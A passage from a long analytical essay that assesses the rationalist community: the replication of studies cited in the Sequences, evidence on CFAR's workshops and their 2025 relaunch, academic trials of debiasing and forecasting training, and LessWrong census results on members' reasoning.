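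Professional psychologists had made the same mistake. Kahneman told readers of *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that they had no choice but to accept the priming results, and in 2017 conceded that he had put too much faith in studies with small samples. The movement's central claim, that people make systematic errors, held up fairly well. Anchoring replicates strongly, and so does the gambler's fallacy, which Sanchez's team used as its check. The psychologist Paul Bloom told the podcast Clearer Thinking that part of the field is shaky and part is sturdy, so throwing everything out would be an overreaction. The more exciting idea, that a person could become much more effective by learning a list of surprising experimental findings, held up less well.

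The community's response was partly impressive, because its writers became close readers of bad studies. Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher popular with rationalists, keeps a long compendium of failures across many sciences, *The Replication Crisis*. His site also preserves *Reversals in psychology*, a 2020 list that gives best estimates of effect sizes rather than verdicts of true or false, with a warning that a failed replication usually weakens the evidence for a claim without proving the opposite. Readers of such lists learn something general about evidence, perhaps more than they learned from the Sequences.

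Alexander's treatment of the religion studies is an example of this habit. In Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club*, written the day after the 2017 replication appeared, he mocked the sculpture experiment but worried that he couldn't explain its result. The statistics were simple, and much of the work had taken place online, where experimenters can't drop hints. Counting two pilot studies, the 2012 paper had seven positive results, and if each had a 5% chance of arising by luck, the odds of all seven doing so were about one in a billion. He considered whether the original team had measured belief in several ways and reported whichever worked, but he could not tell. He decided that he should no longer trust a study just because he could see no flaw in it, and should wait until others had repeated it.

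This is a good example of someone changing his mind about a method in front of a large audience. Alexander's blog post reaches the right conclusion, but he wrote it in a hurry and got some facts wrong. He gives the size of the replication as 411 people, which was the online group alone, and describes them as college students.

The community was less thorough about checking its own core texts. A LessWrong member proposed going through the Sequences study by study to record which of the cited findings had survived, and built some of the tools for doing it. Nobody volunteered to help. Some members replied that they didn't base their reasoning on academic papers, that CFAR had tried its techniques on real students, and that a framework could be useful even if it was false. The proposer answered that Yudkowsky had presented these findings as facts that should change the reader's mind, and that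 excusing them once they failed was the very habit the Sequences warn against. The proposer had the stronger argument. The review would have taken one careful person a few months, and without it new readers of the Sequences have to find out for themselves which of the experiments have held up.

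## What the workshops taught and what they changed

Members who dismissed the failed experiments in the Sequences could at least point to CFAR, which had tried its techniques on students. When CFAR announced its return in September 2025, it said it had run about sixty retreats of four days or more between 2012 and 2020. Three months later it put attendance at about 1,900, counting people more than once if they came to several programmes.

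A standard workshop lasted four and a half days and cost $3,900. For one September workshop, CFAR interviewed applicants for about 25 places at that price and offered limited financial aid. Participants lived together in a large house, usually shared bedrooms, and kept talking through meals and into the evening. In *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*, a participant in the January 2026 workshop near Austin, Texas, describes about six hours of classes a day, each with six to ten students. In the best ones, an instructor gave examples for twenty minutes and the students practised in pairs for forty. Later in the day there were group exercises, such as doing something one had been putting off, and circles of three in which people talked about their lives and some cried.

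The curriculum is a collection of short techniques. In "inner simulator", students picture a plan in motion and notice what they really expect to happen, which may differ from what they say they expect. In "goal factoring", they list the goals that an activity serves and look for a better way to reach each one. In a "resolve cycle", they spend five timed minutes on a problem they had been treating as hopeless. In its notice for a series of workshops near Prague in 2022, CFAR said it had taken some of its material straight from academic research, adapted some from outside practices and invented the rest. Of the two techniques that spread most widely, trigger-action plans came from academic research and double crux was CFAR's own invention.

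### Trigger-action plans

A trigger-action plan ties a small action to something that will happen anyway. Psychologists call this an "implementation intention", a term that Peter Gollwitzer introduced in the 1990s. The student chooses a goal, a trigger and an action, then mentally rehearses the trigger and action together until the trigger brings the action to mind.

Suppose that someone who works on the fourth floor wants more exercise. The plan "take the stairs more often" isn't tied to a particular moment. CFAR's instructors suggest using the feel of the metal door handle on the way into the building as the trigger, which is unmistakable and comes every morning, and looking towards the stairwell as the action. They used to recommend taking the stairs as the action, but when they followed up, they found that students had often trained themselves to feel guilty in the lift instead. A glance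 takes no willpower, and it reminds people of their goal when it is easy to act on.

If-then planning is the best-supported technique CFAR taught. In 2006 Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 studies with more than 8,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations on whether people reached their goals. In 2024 they and a colleague published a much larger meta-analysis of 642 tests, which found effects between about 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the outcome. But in many of those studies people did little more than write down one if-then sentence, so the research doesn't justify a four-day residential workshop with 25 strangers. The technique also belongs to instrumental rationality, since it helps people do what they have already decided to do but doesn't help them judge whether the goal is sensible.

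### Double crux

Double crux is a way of handling disagreement. A crux is a belief that supports another, so that anyone who gave up the first would give up the second. In *Double Crux*, a chapter of the CFAR handbook, Sabien asks two people to look for a statement that they disagree about and that is a crux for both of them.

Sabien's example is school uniforms. Alice thinks pupils should wear them and Bob disagrees. They first make the question specific, perhaps by limiting it to one school. Each then looks for the belief their opinion depends on. Alice finds that she favours uniforms because they make it harder to tell rich children from poor ones. Bob thinks children will show off their money with shoes and phones instead, but admits that he would accept uniforms if they really did hide the difference. They now have a smaller question that someone could research. Before relying on it,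 each imagines the answer going against them. If Alice imagines a study that finds no effect and still wants uniforms, she has another reason, and they repeat the search. Sabien counts this as a success once both accept the same if-then statement, even if neither yet knows the answer.

In an ordinary argument, people have a motive to hide the belief their position most depends on, for instance by putting it in a long list of supporting points. Sabien observes that two people who both want the truth can save a lot of effort by each saying which belief that is.

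The method assumes that a belief has a crux, and many do not. Suppose Alice began at even odds and has four independent reasons for uniforms, each of which multiplies her odds by √2, giving her odds of 4 to 1, or 80% confidence. If any one reason is completely refuted, her odds fall to about 2.8 to 1, or 74%. Her reasoning is sound, yet nothing on Bob's list would change her mind. A commenter on the chapter described another failure, in which several rationalists with no medical training tried to settle whether a surgeon was operating correctly by searching one another's beliefs for cruxes, when they should have consulted a textbook.

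Double crux also involves assuming that the other person is honest. Sabien defends this with the example of a bag of marbles, 70% of them black. Someone who always guesses black is right 70% of the time, while someone who guesses black 70% of the time and white 30% of the time is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). By the same logic, if most people argue in good faith, presuming it of everybody leads to the fewest mistakes. The argument works if all mistakes are equally bad, but trusting a swindler usually does more harm than doubting an honest stranger.

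Sabien labelled the technique preliminary and wrote that it had "yet to receive formal study". None seems to have followed.

### The 2012 trial

CFAR tried to test the workshops as a whole. In the summer of 2012 it admitted some applicants at random, then compared them with those it hadn't admitted by surveying both groups beforehand and again about a year later. It also surveyed their friends about them. Its most direct attempt to measure how well its students reasoned was to interview participants about intellectual topics and score the interviews for epistemic rationality. The scores proved unreliable and took a lot of work, so CFAR never held the second round of interviews.

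CFAR published only a brief summary of the trial's results. In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Keys reports significant increases in emotional stability and in general self-efficacy, the sense that one can solve the problems one meets. He adds that the sample was small and the list of outcomes long, which makes false positives more likely and exaggerates any effects found. CFAR said it had not written up the trial because it was too small to be informative. It conceded that not writing it up was a mistake and promised the full results, which do not seem to have appeared. A member of the comparison group said the failure to publish made the next study harder to trust. The complaint is fair, especially because CFAR taught people to look for unpublished evidence.

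### What had changed a year later

The next study was larger but had no control group. Keys surveyed people who attended a workshop between February 2014 and April 2015, about a week before the workshop and again about a year after it. Of the 196 who answered the first survey, 135 answered the second. Their average age was 27.

The study's summary table lists 24 measures, 13 of which improved significantly. Chance alone would produce about one. The table below gives the main results in standard deviations. The right-hand column is calculated as if the 61 people who never replied had not changed.

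| Measure | Effect in Keys | If non-respondents did not change |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Rate of finding useful techniques | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Happiness | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| General self-efficacy | 0.16 | 0.11 |
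| Emotional stability | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Income | 0.05 (not significant) | |
| Openness to experience | 0.01 (not significant) | |
| Hours worked | −0.10 (not significant) | |

An effect of 0.45 moves an average person to about the 67th percentile of the original group, and one of 0.24 to about the 59th. Participants said they found a useful new technique every 59 days instead of every 98. They heard about new techniques no more often than before, but tried more of them and kept a larger share. Satisfaction with romantic life also rose, which Keys traced to an increase in the share of people in a relationship, from 58% to 67%. Those with a partner were no happier with their love lives than partnered people had been a year earlier.

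The outcomes least prone to wishful thinking changed least. Participants did not earn more, work longer hours, or have more friends they could confide in or stay with. The case for the workshops therefore rests on how participants felt about their lives and described their habits. These results don't show that the workshops failed, because a year is a short time for income to change and longer hours may not be an improvement.

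The study has almost nothing on reasoning itself. Keys writes that epistemic rationality and impact on the world were not its focus. It included four tests of bias, but each person answered a given question either before or after the workshop, so that no one could benefit from seeing it twice. That halved an already small sample. Keys concluded that the sample was probably too small to detect biases in calibration, anchoring and framing at all, even with both groups combined, so the study could not show whether the workshop had reduced them.

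The remaining question was a puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Most people answer that they cannot tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. Before the workshop 34% got it right, and afterwards 43% did. With about sixty people in each group, the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 26. CFAR would have needed about 450 people in each group to detect a nine-point gain reliably. LessWrong readers who took the 2012 survey did slightly better than the workshop's graduates, at 46%.

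### Whether the workshop caused the changes

Keys spends much of the study on other explanations, more candidly than most people who evaluate their own product.

Participants might have been reporting what they thought they ought to say. If they flattered themselves equally on both surveys, the effect would cancel out, but a workshop that taught them which answers were good could bias the results. Keys names two measures where this is likely, planning for obstacles (part of the projects scale) and finding one's emotions helpful, and advises readers to give them less weight. These measures belong to the two largest effects in the table. CFAR was also collecting reports from two friends of each participant, which would have been much better evidence. Keys promised those results too, but they do not seem to have been published.

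Then there are the people who never answered the second survey. If none of them had changed, every effect would shrink to 69% of its reported size, as in the table. Keys thinks this too pessimistic but notes that it is not the worst case, since some of them may have got worse. He looked at the order in which people replied, on the theory that the slowest are most like those who never replied at all. The first tenth to answer had improved far more than everyone else, by 1.29 on a combined scale against 0.43, but among the rest the effect hardly declined. Extending that trend to the missing people cut the average only from 0.54 to 0.51. He also chased the stragglers from two workshops until 88% had answered, and their average was still 0.54. These are good checks, and they make it unlikely that missing people account for much of the result. (The combined scale includes only measures that had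 improved, and its unit is the spread of people's changes, so 0.54 should not be compared with the table.)

People in their twenties might also improve without the workshops. Keys cites surveys in which happiness, life satisfaction and emotional stability do not rise on average over that decade, while conscientiousness rises by about 0.03 a year, far less than the 0.24 rise among participants. Because of scheduling, some people took the second survey after six months and others after eighteen. If they had been improving steadily, the second group should have gained more, but it didn't. This is evidence against gradual improvement, but not against a quick change that would have happened without the workshops.

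The study is weakest at ruling out that people book a workshop when they feel stuck and would have felt less stuck a year later anyway. Keys points out that many sign up months ahead, which gives a low mood time to pass before the first survey. His only other evidence is a poll of five CFAR staff, who rated on a scale from −10 to 10 whether guests tend to arrive at a low or a high point in their lives. Their answers were 3, −4, 3, −2 and 2, an average of 0.4, and all five stressed that they were guessing. These guesses cannot rule out that the timing alone produced an effect of 0.31 on feeling stuck.

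Only a control group could settle this, and Keys explains that CFAR chose not to have one because it would have had to find people who wanted to come and then keep them away for a year. A waiting list would have been less of a burden, and nobody would have lost a place. CFAR could have accepted people in pairs, tossed a coin to decide which of each pair came in spring and which in autumn, and surveyed everyone just before the autumn workshop. With 98 people in each group, this would have detected an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations, and a smaller one after adjusting for the first survey. It still would not have separated the effect of the teaching from the effect of being with the other participants. When a commenter on the Austin participant's account pointed out the missing control group, the participant agreed and suggested a comparison with people who had attended some other rationalist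 gathering.

### What an hour of training can do

While CFAR was running its early workshops, academic psychologists were testing much shorter courses, and they measured the reasoning.

In 2015 Carey Morewedge and colleagues published two experiments in which people either played a computer game or watched a video about common biases. The game gave players practice and personal feedback on their mistakes. Playing it reduced bias scores by at least 32% straight after training and by at least 24% two months or more later. The video reduced them by about 19% both times. The first experiment covered biases including confirmation bias and the tendency to see oneself as less biased than others, and the second covered anchoring and related errors.

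Training that lowers people's scores on a bias test is of little use if the effect disappears outside the test. In 2019 Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge gave the game to 290 graduate students, some before and some after they worked on a business case in an ordinary course. The case had the same structure as the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, and the students did not know that it was connected to the training. Those who had already played the game were less likely to choose the answer that fitted their first hypothesis and ignored the evidence against it. When Hans Korteling and colleagues reviewed the field in 2021, they found only twelve sound studies that followed people for at least two weeks, and only one that tested whether the benefit carried over to a different kind of task. They thought there was not enough evidence to say that such training improves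 decisions in real life.

Forecasting provides a stronger test, because predictions can be checked against what happens. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, competed in a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers estimated the probability of political and economic events, and the researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to a tutorial of less than an hour. Among other things, it taught them to start from how often similar events have happened and to average several estimates. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that the trained forecasters had Brier scores 6 to 11% better than the untrained in each of the four years, on questions that came up over many months. An improvement of that size would lower a score of 0.20 to between about 0.18 and 0.19. Working in teams also improved accuracy.

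This gain is small, but it concerns real events, held up under random assignment and recurred four times. CFAR published no comparably strong evidence about its own students' accuracy. It could have used the same method, adding a few dozen forecasting questions to each survey to find out whether a $3,900 workshop did more than a free tutorial. More recent work, such as the training experiment on conspiracy beliefs, has mostly added similarly modest evidence. The academic results therefore support Yudkowsky's premise that people can learn to reason better, and suggest that a short course improves particular skills modestly. No trial has yet found the general transformation implied by the martial-arts comparison.

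### Salamon's explanation

Anna Salamon, who led much of CFAR's work, has also published searching criticism of it. In *Comment reply*, Salamon (2022) offers what she calls "personal guesswork" about why CFAR made less progress than she had hoped towards an art of rationality that helps with hard problems.

Salamon's main point is that CFAR seldom asked whether a class had helped anyone make progress on a problem outside the workshop. It kept or dropped a class according to how convinced the staff were, how much the students liked it and how much it seemed to change them. Checking for outside progress is slow and unpredictable and rarely impresses anyone, so instructors who tried it were at a disadvantage to those who didn't. Yudkowsky had seen the danger in 2009, when he urged that teachers of rationality should also have a serious occupation besides teaching it. Salamon admits that CFAR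 mostly lacked one. She had hoped that the students' own goals would serve the same purpose, but many of those goals, such as a better career, depend on persuading people at least as much as on seeing what is true.

Her other explanation is what she calls impure motives. Students wanted to belong, and instructors wanted to be admired. She wanted people to work on AI safety, which pulled her towards whatever produced recruits. At workshops that served partly to recruit for MIRI, she avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks, because she wanted the participants to think the staff competent.

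Her longest example is "internal double crux", in which a person holds the double-crux conversation alone, between what they believe in the abstract and what they feel in their gut. She modelled it on the way mathematicians read a proof, going back and forth until a theorem they know to be true also looks obvious. Then she led many people through a ninety-minute version about the dangers of AI. She had meant it to help people think, but she gave it a prominent place largely because it so often persuaded them to take the danger seriously. She now believes that it often let the articulate part of the mind overrule the rest, even when the articulate part was wrong. A man she calls Bob had burned out working on AI safety. After a session with her, he happily reported that he was no longer very worried about burning out again. He went back to the work and burned out again about a year later.

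Salamon's account fits the 2015 figures rather well, though one anecdote proves little and she says only that she has others like it. If CFAR selected classes for the impression they made, the largest gains should appear where students had learned which answer their teachers favoured, and Keys suspected this of his two largest effects.

Salamon passes over a simpler explanation, that whatever holds people back isn't very fixable by training. The commenter she was answering had listed it first among several possibilities. She says that she is leaving out the hypotheses that seem wrong to her, and this is one of them. The academic trials make this explanation hard to dismiss. If good training improves forecasts by a tenth, a better-run CFAR might have produced a more honest workshop with much the same modest results.

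Other commenters thought her too harsh. One, who knew the workshops in Europe, said that CFAR had got quite far, and blamed part of the trouble on the Bay Area, where people are unusually good at raising money and winning followers. The same person pointed out a risk in teaching one skill at a time. People tend to underestimate how long a project will take and to care too little about distant rewards. These errors partly cancel out, so someone who learns to plan accurately but still undervalues the distant future may give up on projects that were worth doing. A professor regretted that CFAR had never packaged its material as a college course, with handouts and exams, that others could teach. That would have been much closer to the course Yudkowsky imagined in 2009.

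Most of the successes Salamon lists are effects on the guests. She says they often became more aware of their choices during a workshop and, to a lesser degree, for some months afterwards, and many met friends and collaborators they would not have met otherwise. She also thinks several of the techniques are useful, including double crux.

### The relaunch

CFAR ran the four Czech workshops of 2022 free of charge, partly as an experiment. According to CFAR, its relaunch began in June 2025 with a mini-workshop at a summer camp, and a full pilot followed in November. The second pilot took place near Austin in January 2026.

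About two-thirds of the material is old. The new third draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, the architect Christopher Alexander and the idea of pride in craftsmanship. CFAR describes the purpose of this new material as "honoring who-ness", meaning respecting the knowledge and habits people already have. The larger changes concern the staff. Salamon's main complaint about the old workshops is that she and some colleagues were trying to do something to their guests, and paid most attention to those who might help with AI safety. Leah, who taught there for a year, also remembers colleagues who saw the job as their best contribution to reducing the risk from AI, whereas she told people that she taught defensive driving for the brain. CFAR no longer presents its workshops as a way to improve the long-term future. All its instructors now work very part-time, so that none of them depends on it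 for an income or a purpose. Salamon says Yudkowsky recommended this years earlier, but she didn't believe him.

Workshops now cost $2,000 to $5,000, depending on income. The top price is slightly lower than the old fee, adjusted for inflation. CFAR will refund anyone who decides two weeks after getting home that the workshop wasn't worth it. Its leaders also wanted people to call it "a" Center for Applied Rationality, to show that it did not claim to be the only one. Readers found this so awkward that the leaders settled for asking people to do it when convenient.

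The evidence so far consists of guests' and instructors' impressions. CFAR reports that guests at the November workshop rated "Questing" above every other activity. They took turns of about ten minutes as a "hero", who works on any problem, and a "sidekick", who helps as directed. Similar exercises used to leave people feeling hurried or attacked, but this one did not. As far as Salamon can tell, the problem of power over guests is solved. But in 2022 she blamed the same kind of feedback, exit surveys and the instructors' own sense of how things went, for leading CFAR astray. She lists the shortage of real-world checks as an unsolved puzzle and envies the Burning Man festival, where people experimenting with their identities also have to repair electronic sculptures in a windstorm.

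The Austin participant reports a more concrete benefit, saying that talking a research problem through with instructors during Questing saved at least twenty hours of work. The participant concedes that the same advice was probably available elsewhere, and that the trip may not have been worthwhile given the day of flights from Australia.

The November workshop lost about $28,400. CFAR expected to hold about four workshops in 2026, but by June it had held only one, in January, and announced another for the autumn. CFAR says in its published principles that most of its material has not been tested in randomised trials and that "maximum data-backedness" is not a goal. It might have been less frank about this in 2012. Given these principles, the new workshops are unlikely to answer the questions the old ones left open.

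### A former colleague's warning

The most serious objection to the relaunch came from Duncan Sabien, who had been CFAR's curriculum director and wrote its handbook. In a comment on the September announcement, he wrote that he would strongly discourage friends and relatives from going. He did not trust some members of the team to look after people who were examining their problems and values among strangers, under instructors with higher status. He said he had seen staff put their own agendas ahead of participants' interests, often without saying so. He estimated that this was not a problem for at least 95% of participants. He had advised against the project privately in 2022 and received no reply.

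Sabien gave no details, saying that constraints he regretted prevented him. One reader objected that a warning without details can hang over an organisation for years because nobody can answer it. Salamon denied the charge. She said that she had felt a duty of care throughout and generally told participants when she hoped to recruit them. She acknowledged errors in how the group shaped its members' thinking, but insisted that staff had kept to ordinary standards of honesty and kindness. A colleague who had worked on the MIRI recruitment workshops agreed that it was strange to support people through intimate conversations and then decide in a staff meeting not to select them, but knew of nobody whom the staff had exploited. Other former participants and staff wrote that CFAR had done them lasting good.

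These accounts can all be true. As Sabien pointed out, if a few staff members treated a few guests badly, most colleagues and nearly all guests would have seen nothing wrong. Outsiders cannot check his claim, but he had worked there for years and had nothing obvious to gain from making it. Salamon conceded part of it. She wrote that she had harmed people, mostly outside the standard workshops, by engaging with parts of their minds that were not ready for outside pressure. She added that some guests had probably suffered subtle damage that neither they nor CFAR could easily detect.

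The measurable harm is rare. Of about 1,800 attendees, Salamon knew of two who had a full manic or psychotic episode at a workshop or shortly afterwards. One had taken cannabis there, and both had probably had milder episodes before. She also knew of one episode in someone CFAR had accepted who had not yet attended. In the general population, roughly 27 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year, so one would expect about half a case among 1,800 people in a year and far less than that in the weeks around a workshop. Two cases are too few for a firm estimate, and the comparison is rough because the population rate excludes most mania and CFAR's guests were young and unusual in other ways. CFAR now advises people with a history of mania or psychosis to stay away, or at least to talk to a psychiatrist first, and asks everyone to leave recreational drugs at home.

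## What the community's norms are and whether members reason better

Most rationalists have never been to a CFAR workshop. In the 2024 LessWrong census, a volunteer survey of the site's readers, only 18 of the 269 people who answered the question had attended a full one. Anything the others learned came from reading and from spending time with people who expect certain habits of one another.

### The habits members expect of one another

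Members try to put probabilities on their claims. A forecast of 70% can be scored, whereas someone who says a thing will "probably" happen can claim to have been right either way. Numbers also make it easier to change one's mind a little, since moving from 70% to 55% is less embarrassing than switching sides.

Betting discourages careless claims. The economist Alex Tabarrok called a bet a tax on bullshit, because people who will assert something often hesitate to put money on it. In 2017 Yudkowsky and another economist, Bryan Caplan, bet on the end of the world. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity is still here at the start of 2030. But a rich person risks less by betting than a poor one does, and the parties need an outcome that both can observe, which rules out most arguments about morals or history.

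Members are also supposed to say what would change their minds, so that nobody defends a position that no evidence could count against. CFAR's double crux turned this into a procedure for two people. Steelmanning is meant to stop people from feeling they have won after beating a weak version of an opposing view. But a commenter on Slate Star Codex's *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls* (2017) observed that steelmanning is something to do alone to understand an idea. In a live argument it tends to come across as frustrating or rude, because the version one person thinks strongest is usually not the one the other person holds.

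Another norm is to judge an idea separately from whoever proposed it, so that a sound argument isn't dismissed because an enemy or a crank made it. Yudkowsky defended this by arguing that once you fully understand an argument, the authority of the person who made it adds no further evidence. But people can rarely check every step, and when they can't, the speaker's record and motives are evidence.

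The remaining two norms concern conduct. "Taking ideas seriously" means acting on what one's beliefs imply rather than just discussing them. "Agency" means asking what would actually achieve a goal and then doing it, even if it is odd, such as writing to a stranger for help or founding an institute without a degree. Anna Salamon argued in a 2010 LessWrong post that people don't do this by default, and instead pursue their ambitions mostly by copying those around them. Embarrassment and convention can protect people from acting on a bad argument. Both norms remove that protection, which some groups in the community later needed.

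Members follow these two norms less than the others. In the 2024 census, the median respondent gave cryonics a 10% chance of working. Only 5% had signed up, and another 20% said they would like to but had not got around to it.

### Votes and moderators

LessWrong can enforce some of this through its readers' votes. A long-standing member with a high score has a vote worth several times a newcomer's. Since 2022 readers have been able to vote separately on a comment's quality and on whether they agree with it. With a single vote, a well-argued comment that most readers disagreed with would get too low a score to be noticed. Under the site's guidelines, commenters should explain rather than persuade, offer predictions and admit mistakes.

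Moderators choose which posts go on the front page and keep most current politics off it. They also limit how often people can write if others keep voting their comments down. Yudkowsky argued for this kind of firmness in April 2009, when he warned that online communities die because their decent members are too scrupulous to drive anyone out. Once a year, readers review and vote again on posts that are at least a year old, which allows time for the flaws in fashionable posts to become clear.

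These devices apply to what people write, and a third of the census respondents had never written anything on the site. Votes can't make a person take a bet or act on a belief. Weighted voting also gives the most influence to people whose writing earlier voters liked, so it protects the community's tastes as well as its standards.

### What Berkeley rewarded

In *The Craft is Not The Community* (2017), Sarah Constantin, a rationalist then working in drug development, questioned whether the stated norms described the community at all. She argued that a company's real values are what it rewards and punishes, regardless of what it professes. By that standard, she wrote, the core value of the rationalists in Berkeley was "unconditional tolerance of weirdos".

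She was praising them. She had friends as neighbours on her street, and members had set up shared houses, the beginnings of mutual aid and ways to settle disputes. But she thought such a community was badly suited to projects aimed at the outside world, because those have to reject people who aren't good enough. A home must take people in, and Tesla and MIT would not work if they did the same. She pointed out that rationalists who had started successful companies hired the most competent people they could find, not just other rationalists. She argued that research projects on AI or cognitive bias should likewise recruit computer scientists and psychologists on their records, so that one social group's quirks didn't shape the work.

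One reader objected that the two values were really one, because tolerance of odd people follows from thinking for oneself. Constantin replied that this might have been true around 2012 but wasn't any longer. Others thought the situation she described was a disaster, because people had left their local groups for Berkeley to save the world and had learned to live pleasantly there instead.

Her account is one resident's impression, but the rule she applies is the right one, and applying it gives mixed results. LessWrong rewards careful argument with votes, which its members value. In a shared house, the rewards are friendship and a place to live, which no one gets for a good forecasting record.

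Constantin also doubted that living together made anyone more rational. She first wrote from memory that members scored no better than other educated people on a standard reasoning test, then checked and published a correction. *2012 Survey Results* had shown that LessWrong readers did significantly better on questions about bias than the participants in the original experiments. She concluded that the community might be more rational than average, though this wasn't obvious. Her correction is a good example of the community's norms in practice, but the survey can't show that LessWrong improved anyone's reasoning, because people who enjoy probability puzzles are the most likely to read the site and many of them will have seen the questions before.

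### Who the members are

Any claim about how well rationalists reason depends on who counts as one. Slate Star Codex's *Some Clarifications On Rationalist Blogging* (2019) reported that only 13% of the blog's commenters called themselves rationalists, and Alexander added that almost none of the rationalists he knew in person commented there. *ACX Survey Results 2025*, from the successor blog Astral Codex Ten, reported that about 13% of its 5,975 respondents identified as rationalists or "Less Wrongers" and 44% chose "sorta".

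The LessWrong census comes closer to the core of the movement but has shrunk from 3,083 respondents in 2016 to 279 in 2024. The latest round, the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey*, closed in January 2026, and its results do not seem to have appeared. One aim of its organiser, who writes as Screwtape and helps run rationalist meetups, was to find out what raises the sanity waterline.

The 2024 respondents had an average age of 32. Ninety-two per cent were male at birth, 78% were white and not Hispanic, half lived in the United States and 58% worked in or studied computing. The 66 people who reported an IQ gave an average of 137, a score that about one person in 150 reaches. People with lower scores were probably less likely to report them, but the 73 who gave an SAT score averaged 1,493 out of 1,600, which is also very high. Two in five had read nearly all of the Sequences.

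About 63% of census respondents had grown up in families that believed in God, and 78% were now atheists. This isn't clear evidence of success for Yudkowsky, because the website appealed to atheists from the beginning and the census doesn't show whether people lost their faith before or after they found it.

### A worked example of calibration

Calibration is the easiest reasoning skill to score, but measuring it takes many predictions.

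| Stated probability | Predictions | Came true | Expected if well calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 31 | 30 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 24 |
| 95% | 20 | 17 | 19 |

Her 60% predictions are well calibrated. Her 80% predictions came true 70% of the time and her 95% predictions 85% of the time, so she seems overconfident when she feels sure. Even 100 predictions don't prove this, because a perfectly calibrated person would get at least three of the twenty 95% predictions wrong about one time in thirteen.

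Her Brier score (lower is better) is 0.212. If she had said 62%, 70% and 85%, matching how often the events happened, it would have been 0.206. Correcting her overconfidence would therefore improve her score very little, because most of her error comes from not knowing enough about the events. Calibration is also of limited value on its own, since someone who gives heads a 50% chance on every coin toss is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about how any toss will land.

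### What the census found

Screwtape scored a few predictions from the 2023 census, including whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 before the end of 2024 and whether the Dow Jones share index would rise by the following July. The 80 people who answered all of these questions averaged 0.213, close to the invented forecaster above. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Those who had read nearly all of the Sequences scored 0.212, almost the same as everyone else. People with more than five years in the community did better, at 0.202, but chance could easily produce that gap among so few. The best score came from someone who had joined within the past two years and read less than a quarter of the Sequences, and the worst from someone who had read nearly all of them.

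Two single questions from 2024 give conflicting evidence about whether respondents were overconfident. In one, they guessed the number of interconnected rail stations in Tokyo and gave the probability that they were within 10% of the right answer, 882. The average probability was 20%, but none of the 240 respondents was that close. This looks like overconfidence, but everyone was misjudging the same fact, so it is more like one mistake than 240 separate ones. In the other, they gave the probability that their IQ was above that of most respondents. Half of any group is above its median, so the answers should average about 50%, and they averaged 54%. In many studies, people asked to rank themselves on a flattering trait overrate themselves by much more.

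Screwtape also looked for the conjunction fallacy, the error of thinking two events together are more likely than one of them alone. Respondents got different questions depending on whether their birthday fell on an odd or even date. One half estimated separately the chances of new tariffs under President Trump and of certain government spending cuts, and averaged 36% and 23%. The other half estimated the chance of both together and averaged 26%. This is higher than the 23% for the spending cuts alone, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

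Readers of nearly all the Sequences avoided the error, averaging 23% for the cuts and 19% for both events. The published averages imply that everyone else gave about 23% and 30%. This is the best evidence in the census that the reading helped, and the difference between the two groups is about twice its standard error. But Screwtape compared several groups on several tests without choosing a hypothesis in advance, and in such a search something will usually look significant. The Sequences also discuss this fallacy by name, so their readers may have recognised the question.

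The last test checked whether respondents valued things consistently. They said what a month of LessWrong was worth to them in dollars, what they would pay for five more IQ points, how many points they would give up to keep using AI chatbots for a year, and how LessWrong compared in value with the chatbots. If a person's answers are consistent, multiplying them together should give the original price. The median respondent missed by a factor of 33, and the median among people who had read the Sequences by a factor of 38. The wording was partly to blame, and a fifth IQ point may be worth less than the first. Still, these results don't suggest that reading the Sequences made people's values more coherent. In *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census Request for Comments*, Screwtape planned to include more such evaluations in the 2025 census.

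### Forecasts with names attached

Public forecasts are better evidence than surveys because forecasters can't revise them afterwards. Alexander's yearly predictions have been close to well calibrated overall, although he picks the questions himself and some concern his own life. The forecasting group Samotsvety, several of whose members write on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum, finished first by a wide margin in a tournament run by a research centre at Georgetown University. People form a team like that because they are already good at forecasting, so its success is little evidence of what the community taught them.

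"Superforecasters" are the people who do best in Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments. In a 2020 Effective Altruism Forum thread about the essay *Where are all the successful rationalists?*, a commenter gave a 60% chance that a poll would find more than a quarter of them had some contact with the rationalist community. The commenter later reported having most likely been wrong. Even a poll that confirmed the guess would not have shown whether the community produces good forecasters or attracts them.

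Yudkowsky made one of his clearest forecasts jointly with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected AI to advance more gradually than Yudkowsky did. They looked for an event that their theories gave different odds, and chose an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16% and Christiano gave it 8%. Two companies' systems reached that standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's by two to one, though neither did well, since both had thought it unlikely.

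### The COVID-19 warnings

Members most often cite the pandemic as proof of their good judgement. On 27 February 2020 Jacob Falkovich published an essay, "Seeing the Smoke", on his blog, Putanumonit. The title alludes to a 1968 experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where people were filling in forms. Three-quarters of those sitting alone reported it, but only one in ten did when two actors in the room ignored it. Falkovich thought the public was behaving the same way: the facts about the virus were available and alarming, but everyone was waiting for permission to act. Other rationalists had already stocked up on food, and the World Health Organization did not call the outbreak a pandemic until 11 March.

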